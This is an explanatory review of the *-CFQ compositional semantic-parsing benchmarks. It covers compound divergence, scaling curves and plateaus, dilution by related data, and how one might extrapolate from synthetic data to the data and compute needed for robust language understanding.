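# Estimating the data and compute needed for robust language understanding from synthetic compositional benchmarks

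## Compositional benchmarks, scaling curves and the proposed estimate

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A person who knows the words "sibling" and "director" can understand a question about a director's sibling without having seen it before. In the late 2010s, researchers began to test machine learning systems for this ability with synthetic benchmarks, which are large sets of commands or questions that a program generates from fixed grammar and vocabulary rules. Because the experimenters write the rules, they know which parts and combinations each example contains, information that nobody has for ordinary text.

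A separate line of research plots scaling curves, which show how a system's error falls as its training data, size or computing budget grows. Many of these curves are regular enough that researchers extend them past the largest experiment they can run.

In *\*-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues at Google (2020) combined compositional benchmarks with scaling curves. They trained a Transformer (the neural network design behind today's large language models) on machine-generated question datasets that differed in size and in rule scope, meaning the number of rules behind each dataset. Their broadest rule set, X-CFQ, has 799 rules. In the closing section, they named a further goal of estimating the data and computing power that the methods of the time would need for robust language understanding "across arbitrary domains and syntax". They would base this on their measured curves and an estimate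 of "the effective number of language features in full natural language" compared with X-CFQ. The proposal is one sentence long and contains no formula.

Nobody appears to have published the estimate since Tsarkov and colleagues presented their work at the AAAI conference in 2021. The datasets are available through TensorFlow's *star_cfq* page, but searches by title, author and topic turn up only related work. The closest is *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, in which Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) asked how much data a model needs to learn the structure of an artificial grammar, then checked one prediction of their theory on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia. They did not calculate a total for English. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) reports how data needs grow with vocabulary on small artificial tasks. *Deriving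 Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses no synthetic data and predicts the slope of the data curve from measurements on real text.

### From a question to a database query

The task in these datasets is semantic parsing: turning a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute. The original dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions or CFQ, comes from Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. It holds 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people and companies that make them. Each comes with a query in SPARQL, a database language, for the public knowledge base Freebase. One of the questions is "Did Agustin Almodovar executive produce Deadfall". With placeholders in place of the two names, so that the system need not learn who anyone is, the pair looks like this:

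```
Did M0 executive produce M1

SELECT count(*) WHERE {
  M0 ns:film.producer.films_executive_produced M1
}
```

The query counts the Freebase facts that link the first entity to the second by the relation "executive produced". The count is zero, so the answer is no.

A predicted query counts as correct only if it matches the reference query exactly, so even a harmless change in the order of the clauses is an error. Such changes account for 0.6% of the Transformer's test items on one split. The language is also narrower than a full natural language. Keysers and colleagues largely excluded ambiguity, and they listed negation, quantifiers and comparatives among the features they would like to add later.

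### Atoms, compounds and compound divergence

An atom is a single generating rule, and a compound is a combination of such rules. In a toy example from Keysers and colleagues, the training set contains two questions, "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets use the same verbs, names and question patterns equally often, but the test set pairs the verbs and patterns differently. A system that has learned "who" questions and the verb "produce" separately should handle the test questions, while one that has memorized whole phrases will fail.

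Compound divergence puts a number on this:

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9

Here pₖ is compound k's share of all compounds in the training set, and qₖ is its share in the test set. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no compound in common. In the toy example it is 1 if only verb–pattern pairs are counted. The real measure also counts other and larger combinations, with weights that limit double counting. The unequal exponents reflect a judgement that whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs. A compound that makes up half of the test set and only 1% of the training set still adds 0.34 to the sum, against 0.5 if the shares were equal. For atoms, both exponents are 0.5, which penalises unequal shares much more heavily, so the same mismatch would add only 0.07.

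A greedy algorithm builds a hard test by starting with empty training and test sets and adding one question at a time, each chosen to keep the atom and compound divergences as close as possible to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to get out of a dead end. The resulting "maximum compound divergence" splits have an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (van Zee, 2020), Google's plain-language account of the work, gives this compound divergence as the highest the team could reach. Each split has about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions.

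A Transformer answered 98.5% of questions correctly on a random split but 17.9% on the maximum-divergence splits. One question that every system got wrong in every run was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" The training set had 1,432 questions that joined two verbs in this way and 909 that joined two objects, but none that did both. The incorrect query generated for this question left out the condition that the director edited M1.

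Compound divergence does not fully measure difficulty, though. The systems scored between 29% and 37% on the first of the three maximum-divergence splits, about twice the average over all three, even though the divergence was practically the same. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. Using SCAN, an older and simpler benchmark of navigation commands such as "run left twice", they kept the test set fixed and added more kinds of construction to the training set while keeping its size roughly constant. Divergence increased, but accuracy also rose, from almost zero to between 60% and 90%. They call the notion of compound divergence "too vague" to be a general measure.

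Within one dataset and one way of splitting it, divergence is a good way to control difficulty, and on CFQ it accounts for over 80% of the variation in accuracy. Its values are not comparable across datasets, so a target such as "5% error at divergence 0.7" has a clear meaning only for CFQ-style splits. The standard definition also needs rule-generated data. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts it to questions that people wrote by taking the atoms and compounds from each question's formal query instead, but ordinary web text has no such queries.

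### Scaling curves and why they flatten

The simplest scaling curve is a power law, error = k · N^(−a), where N is the number of training examples and a is the scaling exponent. On a plot with logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope −a, so two points are enough to read off the exponent:

a = log(e₁/e₂) / log(N₂/N₁)

A hypothetical system has an error of 10% after 10,000 examples and 2.5% after 160,000. The error fell by a factor of 4 while the data grew by a factor of 16, so the exponent is a = log 4 / log 16 = 0.5. To get from 2.5% to 0.1%, the error must fall by a further factor of 25, which takes 25^(1/0.5) = 625 times the data, or 100 million examples. If the exponent were 0.4, the answer would be 500 million. A small mistake in the exponent therefore causes a large mistake in the estimate, and two points can't show whether the real curve is a straight line on log-log axes.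 *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues that a scaling law must predict accurately beyond the data used to fit it, since a good fit within the observed range proves little.

Real scaling curves follow a power law over only part of their range. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) divides them into three regions. With very little data, a model does hardly better than guessing. With more data, its error falls as a power law. Eventually the error reaches a floor that no amount of data can lower, for instance because some of the labels are wrong.

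A model that is too small produces a plateau as well. The usual way to write this down comes from the study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the amount of training text. E is the floor on the loss, which should correspond to the unpredictability of the text itself. This floor differs between corpora. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) puts it at about 1.84 for one web corpus and 1.69 for a more heavily filtered version. If P stays fixed while D grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loss settles above the floor, at E + A/P^α.

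The two kinds of plateau have very different consequences for the proposal. CFQ questions are almost unambiguous and a program wrote all the answers, so the floor should be close to zero. Tsarkov and colleagues saw their curves flatten anyway, and suspected that the fixed model size and fixed number of training steps were the cause. If they are right, the curve for a larger model would keep falling along the same line.

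### From data to compute

The standard rule for training compute comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For every token (a word or piece of a word), running the network forwards takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. That makes six:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

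with C in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and D now in tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The rule needs a model size, which a data estimate does not supply. The common shortcut is to assume the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting P = D/20 gives C ≈ 0.3 · D², so ten times the data means a hundred times the compute. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who care about running costs deliberately train smaller models on far more text.

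D counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so ten passes over a dataset take as much compute as one pass over a dataset ten times the size. The fitted exponents also depend on what one counts as compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports compute exponents from 0.065 to 0.074 for the same training runs, depending on the formula. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 43,000 times the compute with an exponent of 0.065 and about 12,000 times with 0.074.

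### The estimate as a recipe

Tsarkov and colleagues left the arithmetic open, so any recipe is a reconstruction. A natural one starts from a point on the benchmark curve, with error e₀ at N₀ examples, and a target error e*:

N = N₀ · (e₀/e*)^(1/a) · F^g

F is the feature ratio, the effective number of features in the full language divided by the number in the benchmark. The exponent g measures how fast the need for data grows with F. The estimate has four steps, and each depends on an assumption.

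1. Choose the error threshold e*. This assumes that an error on the benchmark, a query that differs from the reference query, is a fair stand-in for a failure to understand language in general.
2. Extend the benchmark curve down to e*. This assumes that the power law continues below the lowest measured error, and that a larger model removes the plateau.
3. Multiply by F^g. This assumes that a single number can describe how much bigger a full language is, and that extra features raise the data requirement by the same factor at every error level, without changing the slope or adding a new plateau.
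4. Convert the examples to tokens, choose a model size and apply the compute rule. This assumes that a tokens-per-parameter ratio from next-word prediction also suits a system that learns from question–query pairs.

The first two steps have a good precedent. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) asked experts what accuracy would be desirable in several applications, then extended the measured learning curves to that level to calculate how much data each would need. Language tasks needed the most data because their curves had the worst exponents. The curves came from the target domains themselves, so no feature ratio was needed. The 2020 proposal starts from a tiny artificial fragment of English, so its third step has to extrapolate from that fragment to natural language. With F = 100, the multiplier is 100 if g is 1 and 10,000 if g is 2.

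It is also unclear what to count. *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages* (2022) tested the obvious candidate, the size of the machine that generates the data. Size predicted quite well how hard randomly generated artificial languages were to learn, but it failed for SCAN. Written as the same kind of machine, SCAN has 7,728 states, while the largest random language had 100. By that measure, 20,000 examples should have been far too few, yet networks learned SCAN almost perfectly on random splits. This is presumably because SCAN's many states repeat a few regularities, so the proposal depends heavily on what "effective" means.

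The second step also has a weakness, because an exponent from CFQ may be wrong for English even if the benchmark curve is a perfect power law. *Learning Curves Theory for Hierarchically Compositional Data with Power-Law Distributed Features* shows that when a model learns to classify data generated by a grammar whose rule frequencies follow a power law, the exponent of the learning curve depends on that distribution. The CFQ generator deliberately evens out rule frequencies by keeping more of the questions with rare rules and fewer of those with common ones, whereas in natural text a few words and constructions are very common and most are rare.

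### What "robust" could mean

The first step looks like the easy one, but the threshold depends on which error one measures. Suppose the target is 5%.

If "robust" means a low average error on questions like those in training, systems met that standard on CFQ long ago. All three systems that Keysers and colleagues tested stayed above 95% accuracy on a random split, even when trained on a tenth of the training data (fewer than 10,000 questions).

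If robust understanding means a low error on unfamiliar combinations, the same Transformer, trained on the full 96,000 questions, has to cut its error from 82% to about 5%, a factor of 16. With the invented exponent of 0.5 from above, that would take about 270 times the data, or 26 million questions. This estimate may be too low, since Keysers and colleagues saw the gains flatten out at around 80,000 questions.

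Under a third reading, error must be low even in the worst domain. A system with 1% error in nine domains and 20% in a tenth averages 2.9%, well below the threshold, but the tenth domain fails and would need 16 times as much data at the same exponent. Adding a domain can raise the worst error but never lower it, and because "arbitrary" domains have no final list, any test covers only a sample of them.

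Tsarkov and colleagues used random splits for their rule-scope curves. An estimate based on those curves gives the data needed for a low average error, whereas "arbitrary domains and syntax" implies a much stricter standard. Their curves at higher compound divergence come closer to that standard, but only for the narrow rule set of the original CFQ.

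## What the *-CFQ experiments measured

Tsarkov and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment: widening the rule set, testing the network on less familiar combinations, and mixing in training questions from related domains. They used the same small network and the same amount of training almost throughout, so the curves show how more data affects that network, and the effect on a larger one may differ.

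### The rule sets

The original CFQ has 443 rules, of which 211 are grammar rules that produce the English. The rest supply facts about Freebase's categories or help convert a question's meaning into a query. A leaf rule adds a word or property, such as the religion "Buddhist", while a non-leaf rule adds a way of combining phrases. One rule added in \*-CFQ allows the question "Did M0 direct M2 and marry M1", in which each verb has its own object.

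Tsarkov and colleagues built nested rule sets on a common base, B-CFQ, to separate the effects of vocabulary and syntax. L-CFQ adds leaf rules, including ones for television programmes, religions, ethnicities, and more film genres and family relations. N-CFQ adds non-leaf rules, about half of them for prepositions, as in "Who played M3 in M2". X-CFQ has both extensions, and three "half" versions each have about half of the additions.

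The base differs slightly from the original rule set because some features, such as film genres, need new words and new syntax at once. Tsarkov and colleagues therefore added the syntax for genres to the base, then removed gender and ten of the twelve nationalities to keep its size about the same. New words and new syntax still aren't perfectly separated, since L-CFQ has four non-leaf rules that the base lacks and N-CFQ has two extra leaf rules.

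| Rule set | Non-leaf grammar rules | Leaf grammar rules | All rules | Questions (millions) | Domain size (B-CFQ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-CFQ | 55 | 137 | 412 | 8.7 | 1 |
| half-N-CFQ | 62 | 139 | 447 | 8.7 | 1.07 |
| N-CFQ | 70 | 139 | 455 | 8.7 | 1.28 |
| half-L-CFQ | 59 | 236 | 597 | 9.3 | 9.24 |
| L-CFQ | 59 | 324 | 738 | 9.9 | 26.14 |
| half-X-CFQ | 66 | 238 | 602 | 9.3 | 10.14 |
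| X-CFQ | 74 | 331 | 799 | 9.9 | 32.45 |

The last column gives the estimated size of each rule set's domain, meaning the number of different questions it can produce, relative to B-CFQ's. The estimate is the inverse of the share of a dataset's questions that the B-CFQ rules could also have produced. That share is only about 4% for L-CFQ and about 78% for N-CFQ, which makes N-CFQ's domain 1/0.78 = 1.28 times as large as B-CFQ's. The method assumes that each dataset samples its domain fairly evenly.

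### One network, one training budget

The network was a Transformer with two layers and a hidden size of 128, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. The original 2017 Transformer had six layers and a hidden size of 512. Tsarkov and colleagues took their settings from Keysers and colleagues, who had tuned some of them on an earlier, smaller version of CFQ. X-CFQ has about 41 times as many questions as the final CFQ, so the network was not chosen with such large datasets in mind.

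The *-CFQ experiments changed only one setting, the number of training steps, which rose from 35,000 to 500,000. Longer training kept lowering the error, especially on large training sets, but with diminishing returns beyond 500,000 steps. The number of steps was then held fixed, so a run on 8 million questions used as much compute as a run on 10,000, and each question appeared 800 times less often. Most scaling research instead enlarges the model and the data together.

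### Wider rule sets

The rule-scope experiment used random splits, with five training runs for each point. For every rule set, the error fell roughly as a power law until around 100,000 to 300,000 training questions, then began to flatten. The error plateau for X-CFQ was about three times as high as for B-CFQ.

The B-CFQ training data grow almost thirtyfold after the curve flattens. The splits that TensorFlow distributes range from 9,574 to about 8.6 million training questions, each with 95,742 test questions. A few hundred rules fully describe each dataset, but this network did not learn all of them from any of the training sets.

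The kind of rule added affected error more than the number of rules. N-CFQ has 43 more rules than the base and L-CFQ has 326 more, but N-CFQ's error was considerably higher than L-CFQ's and nearly as high as X-CFQ's. Domain size predicts error no better, because L-CFQ's domain is about 20 times as large as N-CFQ's. The number of question patterns (questions with the names, verbs and similar words blanked out) doesn't explain the difference either, since N-CFQ has about 609,000 and L-CFQ about 618,000. The number of non-leaf rules ranks the four main rule sets in the same order as their error, but four rule sets are weak evidence that it works as a general measure.

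The B-CFQ rules could also produce about 78% of N-CFQ's questions. If the network handled those as well as it handled B-CFQ itself, then for the overall error to triple, it would have to fail about ten times as often on the remaining 22%, which use the new constructions, as on the rest. Alternatively, the new syntax may have made the old questions harder too. The published error rates are averages over all the questions in a test set, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

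Tsarkov and colleagues conclude that Transformers are better at putting a new word into a familiar pattern than at handling new and complex rule combinations. Moisio and colleagues argue instead that new structures look harder than new words because benchmarks contain many words of each type but few constructions of each type. They varied both numbers in SCAN and in variants of COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas, and found that variety was as strongly associated with success for structures as for words.

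The \*-CFQ rule sets have the same imbalance. L-CFQ adds 187 leaf rules to the base, many of which are interchangeable, such as the names of religions and languages. N-CFQ adds only 15 non-leaf rules. If Moisio and colleagues are right, the large amount of training that new syntax requires may shrink as a rule set approaches the syntactic variety of real English, and extrapolating from N-CFQ would be too pessimistic. But they tested structures they had withheld from training, and a random split does not deliberately withhold any, so their result applies to the rule-scope curves only by analogy.

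### Less familiar combinations

For the divergence experiment, Tsarkov and colleagues went back to almost the original CFQ rules. The resulting U-CFQ dataset has 444 rules and 9.9 million questions. They randomly sampled a pool of these questions ten times the size of CFQ and split it at compound divergences from 0 to 0.6, slightly short of the original benchmark's 0.7. Each error rate in the table averages up to 36 splits, with five training runs per split.

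| Compound divergence | 10,314 training questions | 30,940 | 103,132 | 309,395 | 618,790 | 1,031,270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.583 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | 0.838 | 0.787 | 0.607 | 0.358 | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| 0.6 | 0.979 | 0.906 | 0.861 | 0.699 | 0.582 | 0.436 |

At the largest training size, even a moderate divergence of 0.2 makes the error eight times as high as on a random split. At 0.6, the network still gets 44% of questions wrong after a million examples. The averages for the harder splits are also less certain. At the largest size, the 95% margin is ±0.009 at divergence 0.2, almost a quarter of the measured error, and ±0.033 at 0.6.

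On the random split, the error stops falling at around 60,000 questions, but at the higher divergences it is still falling at a million questions. The decline starts slowly. At divergence 0.6, the first tenfold increase in data lowers the error only from 98% to 86%, while the second halves it. At 0.2, the first tenfold increase nearly halves the error and the second cuts it to an eighth of its previous level. The fitted exponent therefore depends heavily on whether the fit includes the slow early part, which matters for the worked estimate in the next section.

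Tsarkov and colleagues found no plateau at around 80,000 questions when they trained for 14 times as many steps as Keysers and colleagues, who had taken the flattening there as a sign that more data might not be enough. At divergence 0.6, the error fell from 89% at about 62,000 questions to 44% at a million. Tsarkov and colleagues also changed the pool of questions, so the difference can't be attributed to training time alone, but the result shows that a plateau can come from the set-up rather than from a limit on what more data can do.

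### Why the curves start slowly

Tsarkov and colleagues call the slow start a "warm-up period" and note that it lasts longer at higher divergence, but they do not explain it. Exact-match scoring may partly explain it, because a question with several unfamiliar combinations gives the network several chances to fail. If a question has five such combinations and the network handles each correctly half the time, independently of the others, it answers 3% of such questions correctly. At 80% per combination it answers 33% correctly, and at 95% it answers 77%. Early improvement therefore barely changes the error rate, and the error stays near 100% for longer when questions contain more unfamiliar combinations.

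A second explanation comes from experiments in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. The task takes three symbols as input. The first two determine a hidden value, which together with the third symbol determines the answer. Two pairs with the same hidden value are interchangeable, but a learner that relies on pattern matching can discover this only from examples in which both pairs appear with the same third symbol and lead to the same answer.

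With 50 symbols and 5,000 training examples, every test item in the study already had at least the minimum support of this kind, but one supporting case was not enough in practice. In a network trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy rose quickly on items with many supporting cases, but on items with few it rose only late in a very long training run.

The same mechanism would produce the pattern in the CFQ curves. At high divergence, most combinations in the test set are rare or absent in training, so the network needs more data before it has seen enough questions containing each combination to learn how the parts behave together. The amount needed grows with divergence. The study used random artificial functions rather than CFQ, so this explanation is plausible but unmeasured.

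A larger training set may also help because it is more varied. CFQ has about 49,000 question patterns and U-CFQ about 319,000. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested quantity and variety separately on images. Training on up to four times as many images from the same distribution still left a large gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar combinations of visual attributes. Showing the network more of the possible combinations helped more. In the CFQ divergence experiment, quantity and variety probably grow together, so the curves cannot show which one lowers the error. If variety is mostly responsible, a million near-duplicate questions would lower the error much less than the table suggests.

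The absolute values on the curves also need some caution. Tsarkov and colleagues report that a larger pool of questions lowers accuracy at the same training size and divergence, an artefact of the splitting algorithm. The error of 22% at divergence 0.4 therefore applies to a pool of this size. Even without divergence, results differ between experiments. About 30,000 training questions gave an error of 0.7% on U-CFQ here, but about 3% on B-CFQ in the related-data experiment, although the two rule sets are almost the same size. Tsarkov and colleagues do not explain the difference.

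### Related data and dilution

A wider rule set could raise the error because the test contains harder questions or because the training set is less useful for each question. If a dataset covers religion and television as well as film, a smaller share of it is relevant to any one question about film. Tsarkov and colleagues describe this as diluting the training set. But a wider dataset also shows each old rule in more contexts, which may help the network generalize and so lower the error.

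The *-CFQ experiments used the same 95,742 B-CFQ test questions throughout to isolate the effect of the training set. The training sets combined a fixed number of other B-CFQ questions with between 10,000 and 8 million questions from L-CFQ, X-CFQ or one of their half versions. The added questions excluded any that the B-CFQ rules could have produced.

The related data helped when the network had only 10,000 B-CFQ questions. The error fell roughly as a power law until the training set reached about 100,000 to 300,000 questions, then flattened at about 2% with L-CFQ and 3% with X-CFQ. The benefit was small for the amount of data, since training on 50,000 B-CFQ questions alone would have given the same 2% error.

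With 100,000 B-CFQ questions, adding related data brought only a limited gain, and the error rose again once the added questions greatly outnumbered the original ones. As the ratio approached 100 to 1, the error returned to roughly the plateau seen with 10,000 B-CFQ questions, so having ten times as much relevant data no longer made a difference. With 200,000 or more B-CFQ questions, adding related data did not lower the error.

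The fixed number of training steps probably accounts for part of the rise in error. When 100,000 B-CFQ questions are mixed with 8 million others, only 1.2% of the training examples come from the target domain, so the network spends the equivalent of about 6,000 of its 500,000 steps on the kind of question in the test. Tsarkov and colleagues attribute the rise to the mismatch between the training and test distributions. But they never increased the number of steps along with the data, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of too little training on B-CFQ questions.

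They also say that a more distant domain leads to slower improvement and a higher plateau. Their detailed results support this only in part. Adding new syntax to the new vocabulary did raise the plateau, from 2% with L-CFQ to 3% with X-CFQ, and from 3% with half-L-CFQ to 4% with half-X-CFQ. But each half version left a higher plateau than its full version, even though it is closer to B-CFQ by every measure they report, including domain size and shared vocabulary. One possible reason is that the larger vocabulary of the full versions gave the network more variety to learn the shared syntax from.

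Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, found strong evidence that variety can help, even with equal numbers of training steps. They used a SCAN split in which the verb "jump" appears only on its own during training and in longer commands during testing. The network answered 3% of the test commands correctly. Doubling the training set by adding examples with new verbs raised accuracy to 77%, and with 20 times the data it reached 99.7%. None of the added examples showed "jump" in a longer command.

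The gain was much smaller on GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography that people wrote. Accuracy rose from 42% to 48% with 20 times the data, then fell to 46% with 200 times. Zhou and colleagues suspect the frequency of each basic word caused the drop, which would be a form of dilution, but the drop is within the variation between runs. Wider data can therefore help or hurt at a fixed training budget, so a single multiplier for "more features" is misleading.

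Tsarkov and colleagues countered dilution by repeating the questions from the target domain, B-CFQ, until they made up at least half of the training examples. With 10,000 B-CFQ questions and 100,000 related ones, for instance, each B-CFQ question appeared ten times. Related data then helped in most cases, whereas large amounts of it had done harm without the repetition. The gains were still limited and the curves still flattened, although a ratio other than one-half might improve them. More importantly, the method requires a known target domain, so it does not suit a general system, which cannot give extra weight to every domain at once.

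Dilution, rather than harder test questions, appears to explain most of the rise in error in the rule-scope experiment. When B-CFQ and related questions were mixed in the same proportions as in the wider dataset, the error on B-CFQ questions was only slightly higher than the overall error in the rule-scope experiment at a similar training size.

The evidence is weakest for the kind of rule that hurt performance most. Tsarkov and colleagues left N-CFQ and half-N-CFQ out of their main analysis because both overlap heavily with B-CFQ. Only about 22% of N-CFQ remains after filtering, and those questions may be unusual in other ways. Mixing in half-N-CFQ also gave higher errors than mixing in N-CFQ, contrary to the trend they report elsewhere.

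### Ungrounded questions

CFQ's generator ran each question's query against Freebase, looking for real people, films or companies that satisfied it, and discarded the question if it found none. This step, called grounding, was too slow for millions of questions. It also removed natural questions, such as "What Dutch film editor influenced a person", because Freebase had no matching entry. For \*-CFQ, Tsarkov and colleagues skipped grounding and left the placeholders in the questions instead of replacing them with entity names.

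The result is more questions that nobody would ask. Some require impossible family relations, such as "Was the woman's spouse, sibling, father, and child M2?". Others attach a property to the wrong kind of thing, as in "What did a TV director's religion's TV program star?". In random samples of 50 questions from each dataset, 3 sounded somewhat unnatural in CFQ, 6 in U-CFQ and 24 in X-CFQ. Each strange question still has exactly one correct query, so the task remains well defined, but widening the rules also changed the kind of English in X-CFQ.

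Tsarkov and colleagues tested whether the lack of grounding affects the scaling curves by comparing U-CFQ with O-CFQ, a grounded counterpart that uses the same rules. On random splits, the error was somewhat higher without grounding, but both curves had a similar shape. The team also trained models on U-CFQ and tested them on O-CFQ. These models were less accurate than models trained on the same number of grounded questions, but with much more ungrounded data their accuracy became competitive.

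This is reasonable evidence for small and medium training sets, but the grounded curve ends early. Tsarkov and colleagues give its largest training size as 640,000, which cannot be right, since O-CFQ has only 228,901 questions. The largest O-CFQ training set that TensorFlow distributes has 133,159, the number left after removing the 95,742 test questions. The comparison therefore seems to stop at about the point where the other curves begin to flatten, so it provides little evidence about the plateau. It also covers only the U-CFQ rules and random splits. Nobody ran the same check for the high-divergence splits or for X-CFQ, where almost half of the sampled questions sounded unnatural.

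### What the experiments did not vary

Tsarkov and colleagues did not vary network size, so they could not test their suspicion that the fixed model size and training budget cause the plateau. They used a single architecture, whereas Keysers and colleagues had compared three. They also trained every network from scratch and left pretraining on ordinary text for later work. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2022) studied model size using pretrained models, and its results are part of the case against a stable curve.

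The *-CFQ experiments never varied rule scope and compound divergence together. At about a million training questions, the error on U-CFQ is 0.5% on a random split and 22.4% at divergence 0.4. Going from B-CFQ to X-CFQ roughly triples the error plateau on random splits. If the two effects multiply, a network trained on a million X-CFQ questions would have an error of about 67% at divergence 0.4. If they add, the error would be about 23%. Any estimate for unfamiliar combinations across many domains therefore depends on an untested assumption that the effects multiply, add, or combine in some way between the two.

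## The case for extrapolating, with a worked estimate

Estimating the data and compute needed to learn a full language requires starting from a dataset with a known number of rules and a difficulty that experimenters can control. Unlike web text, generated datasets such as X-CFQ meet both requirements.

The lowest achievable loss, or floor, is also unknown for web text. As *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out, the entropy of natural language (its average unpredictability) has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generating model to calculate it from. Anyone extrapolating a web-text curve therefore has to estimate the floor from that same curve. For CFQ-style questions, the floor is close to zero by design.

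There is recent evidence that knowing how the data were made improves extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) describes AI agents trained in generated software environments, where the experimenters set the number of apps, the number of tasks per app, and the number and complexity of the data profiles behind each task. A scaling law based only on the amount of data had an average error of 0.171 in the top quarter of the compute range, compared with 0.029 for a law that included these settings. In the second law, more apps and richer profiles raise the ceiling on performance, much as rule scope changes the plateau in \*-CFQ. However, this was a short extrapolation, and the calculation below extrapolates much further.

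Power laws have often held over wide ranges of scale. Tsarkov and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* for a relationship between loss and data that persists over many orders of magnitude, as long as the model grows too. Power laws also appear with synthetic data, so they don't depend on some peculiarity of natural text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites synthetic datasets for which researchers can derive the exponent, and others, such as random walks on graphs, that produce power-law curves even though the data have no explicit power-law structure.

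Researchers could also make generated data more like natural language in steps. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* uses a series of datasets that starts with random graphs and word-pair statistics, continues with text sampled from Transformers of one, two and four layers, and ends with real web text. The estimated entropy falls from 5.40 for the word-pair model to 4.04 and 3.81 for text from the one- and two-layer Transformers, and to 3.18 for web text, since richer structure makes the next token easier to predict. If scaling exponents changed smoothly along such a series, one could correct a benchmark exponent before applying it to English.

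### A precedent: bits of knowledge per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) have already extrapolated from synthetic data to real text. In *Physics of Language Models*, they used synthetic data to measure how much factual knowledge a language model can store, then estimated how large a model would need to be to store the contents of Wikipedia and every English textbook.

They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer drawn at random from fixed lists. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ equally likely combinations, so each person's attributes carry 47.6 bits of information. After training, Allen-Zhu and Li converted the model's loss on the attributes into bits:

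bits learned per person = log₂(S) − loss / ln 2

S is the number of combinations, and the loss is summed over one person's attributes. A model that predicts every attribute perfectly has zero loss and counts as storing all 47.6 bits, while one that guesses at random counts as storing none. A similar term covers the names. Dividing the total bits by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity ratio.

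When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width.

Allen-Zhu and Li then extrapolated from 2 bits per parameter to a model with 7 billion parameters, which could store 14 billion bits. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words, and they estimated that all English textbooks contain at most 16 billion, assuming 100,000 distinct books of 160,000 words each. They believe these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a 7-billion-parameter model would be large enough to store it.

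The \*-CFQ proposal likewise combines a constant measured on controlled data with a count of what real language contains. The count is the weak point in both cases. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the constant in great detail but never measured the knowledge in real text, and their conclusion holds only if that text averages less than about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

The constant also depends on training conditions, which are much less favourable on the web. With 100 appearances per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was other, rarely repeated biographies, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. At 0.05 bits per parameter, storing 14 billion bits would take 280 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. A special marker at the start of each useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor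 of 2, so capacity depends heavily on how the data are presented.

Later studies agree that capacity grows roughly in proportion to model size, but their estimates of the constant differ by more than a factor of four. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on strings of random tokens, which leave nothing to generalize, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a pretrained model, and notes that the adapter's true capacity may be higher.

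Morris and colleagues then tested a prediction on real text. The larger a dataset is relative to a model's capacity, the harder it is to tell whether the model was trained on a particular passage. They fitted a formula for this to small models, then used it to calculate how much text two larger models should train on to give detection scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 means guessing. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96 for the model with 1.56 billion parameters, and 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98 for the one with 124 million. These are good predictions for models many times larger than those used to fit the formula. But the formula's constants came from experiments on web text, so only the capacity figure came from synthetic data.

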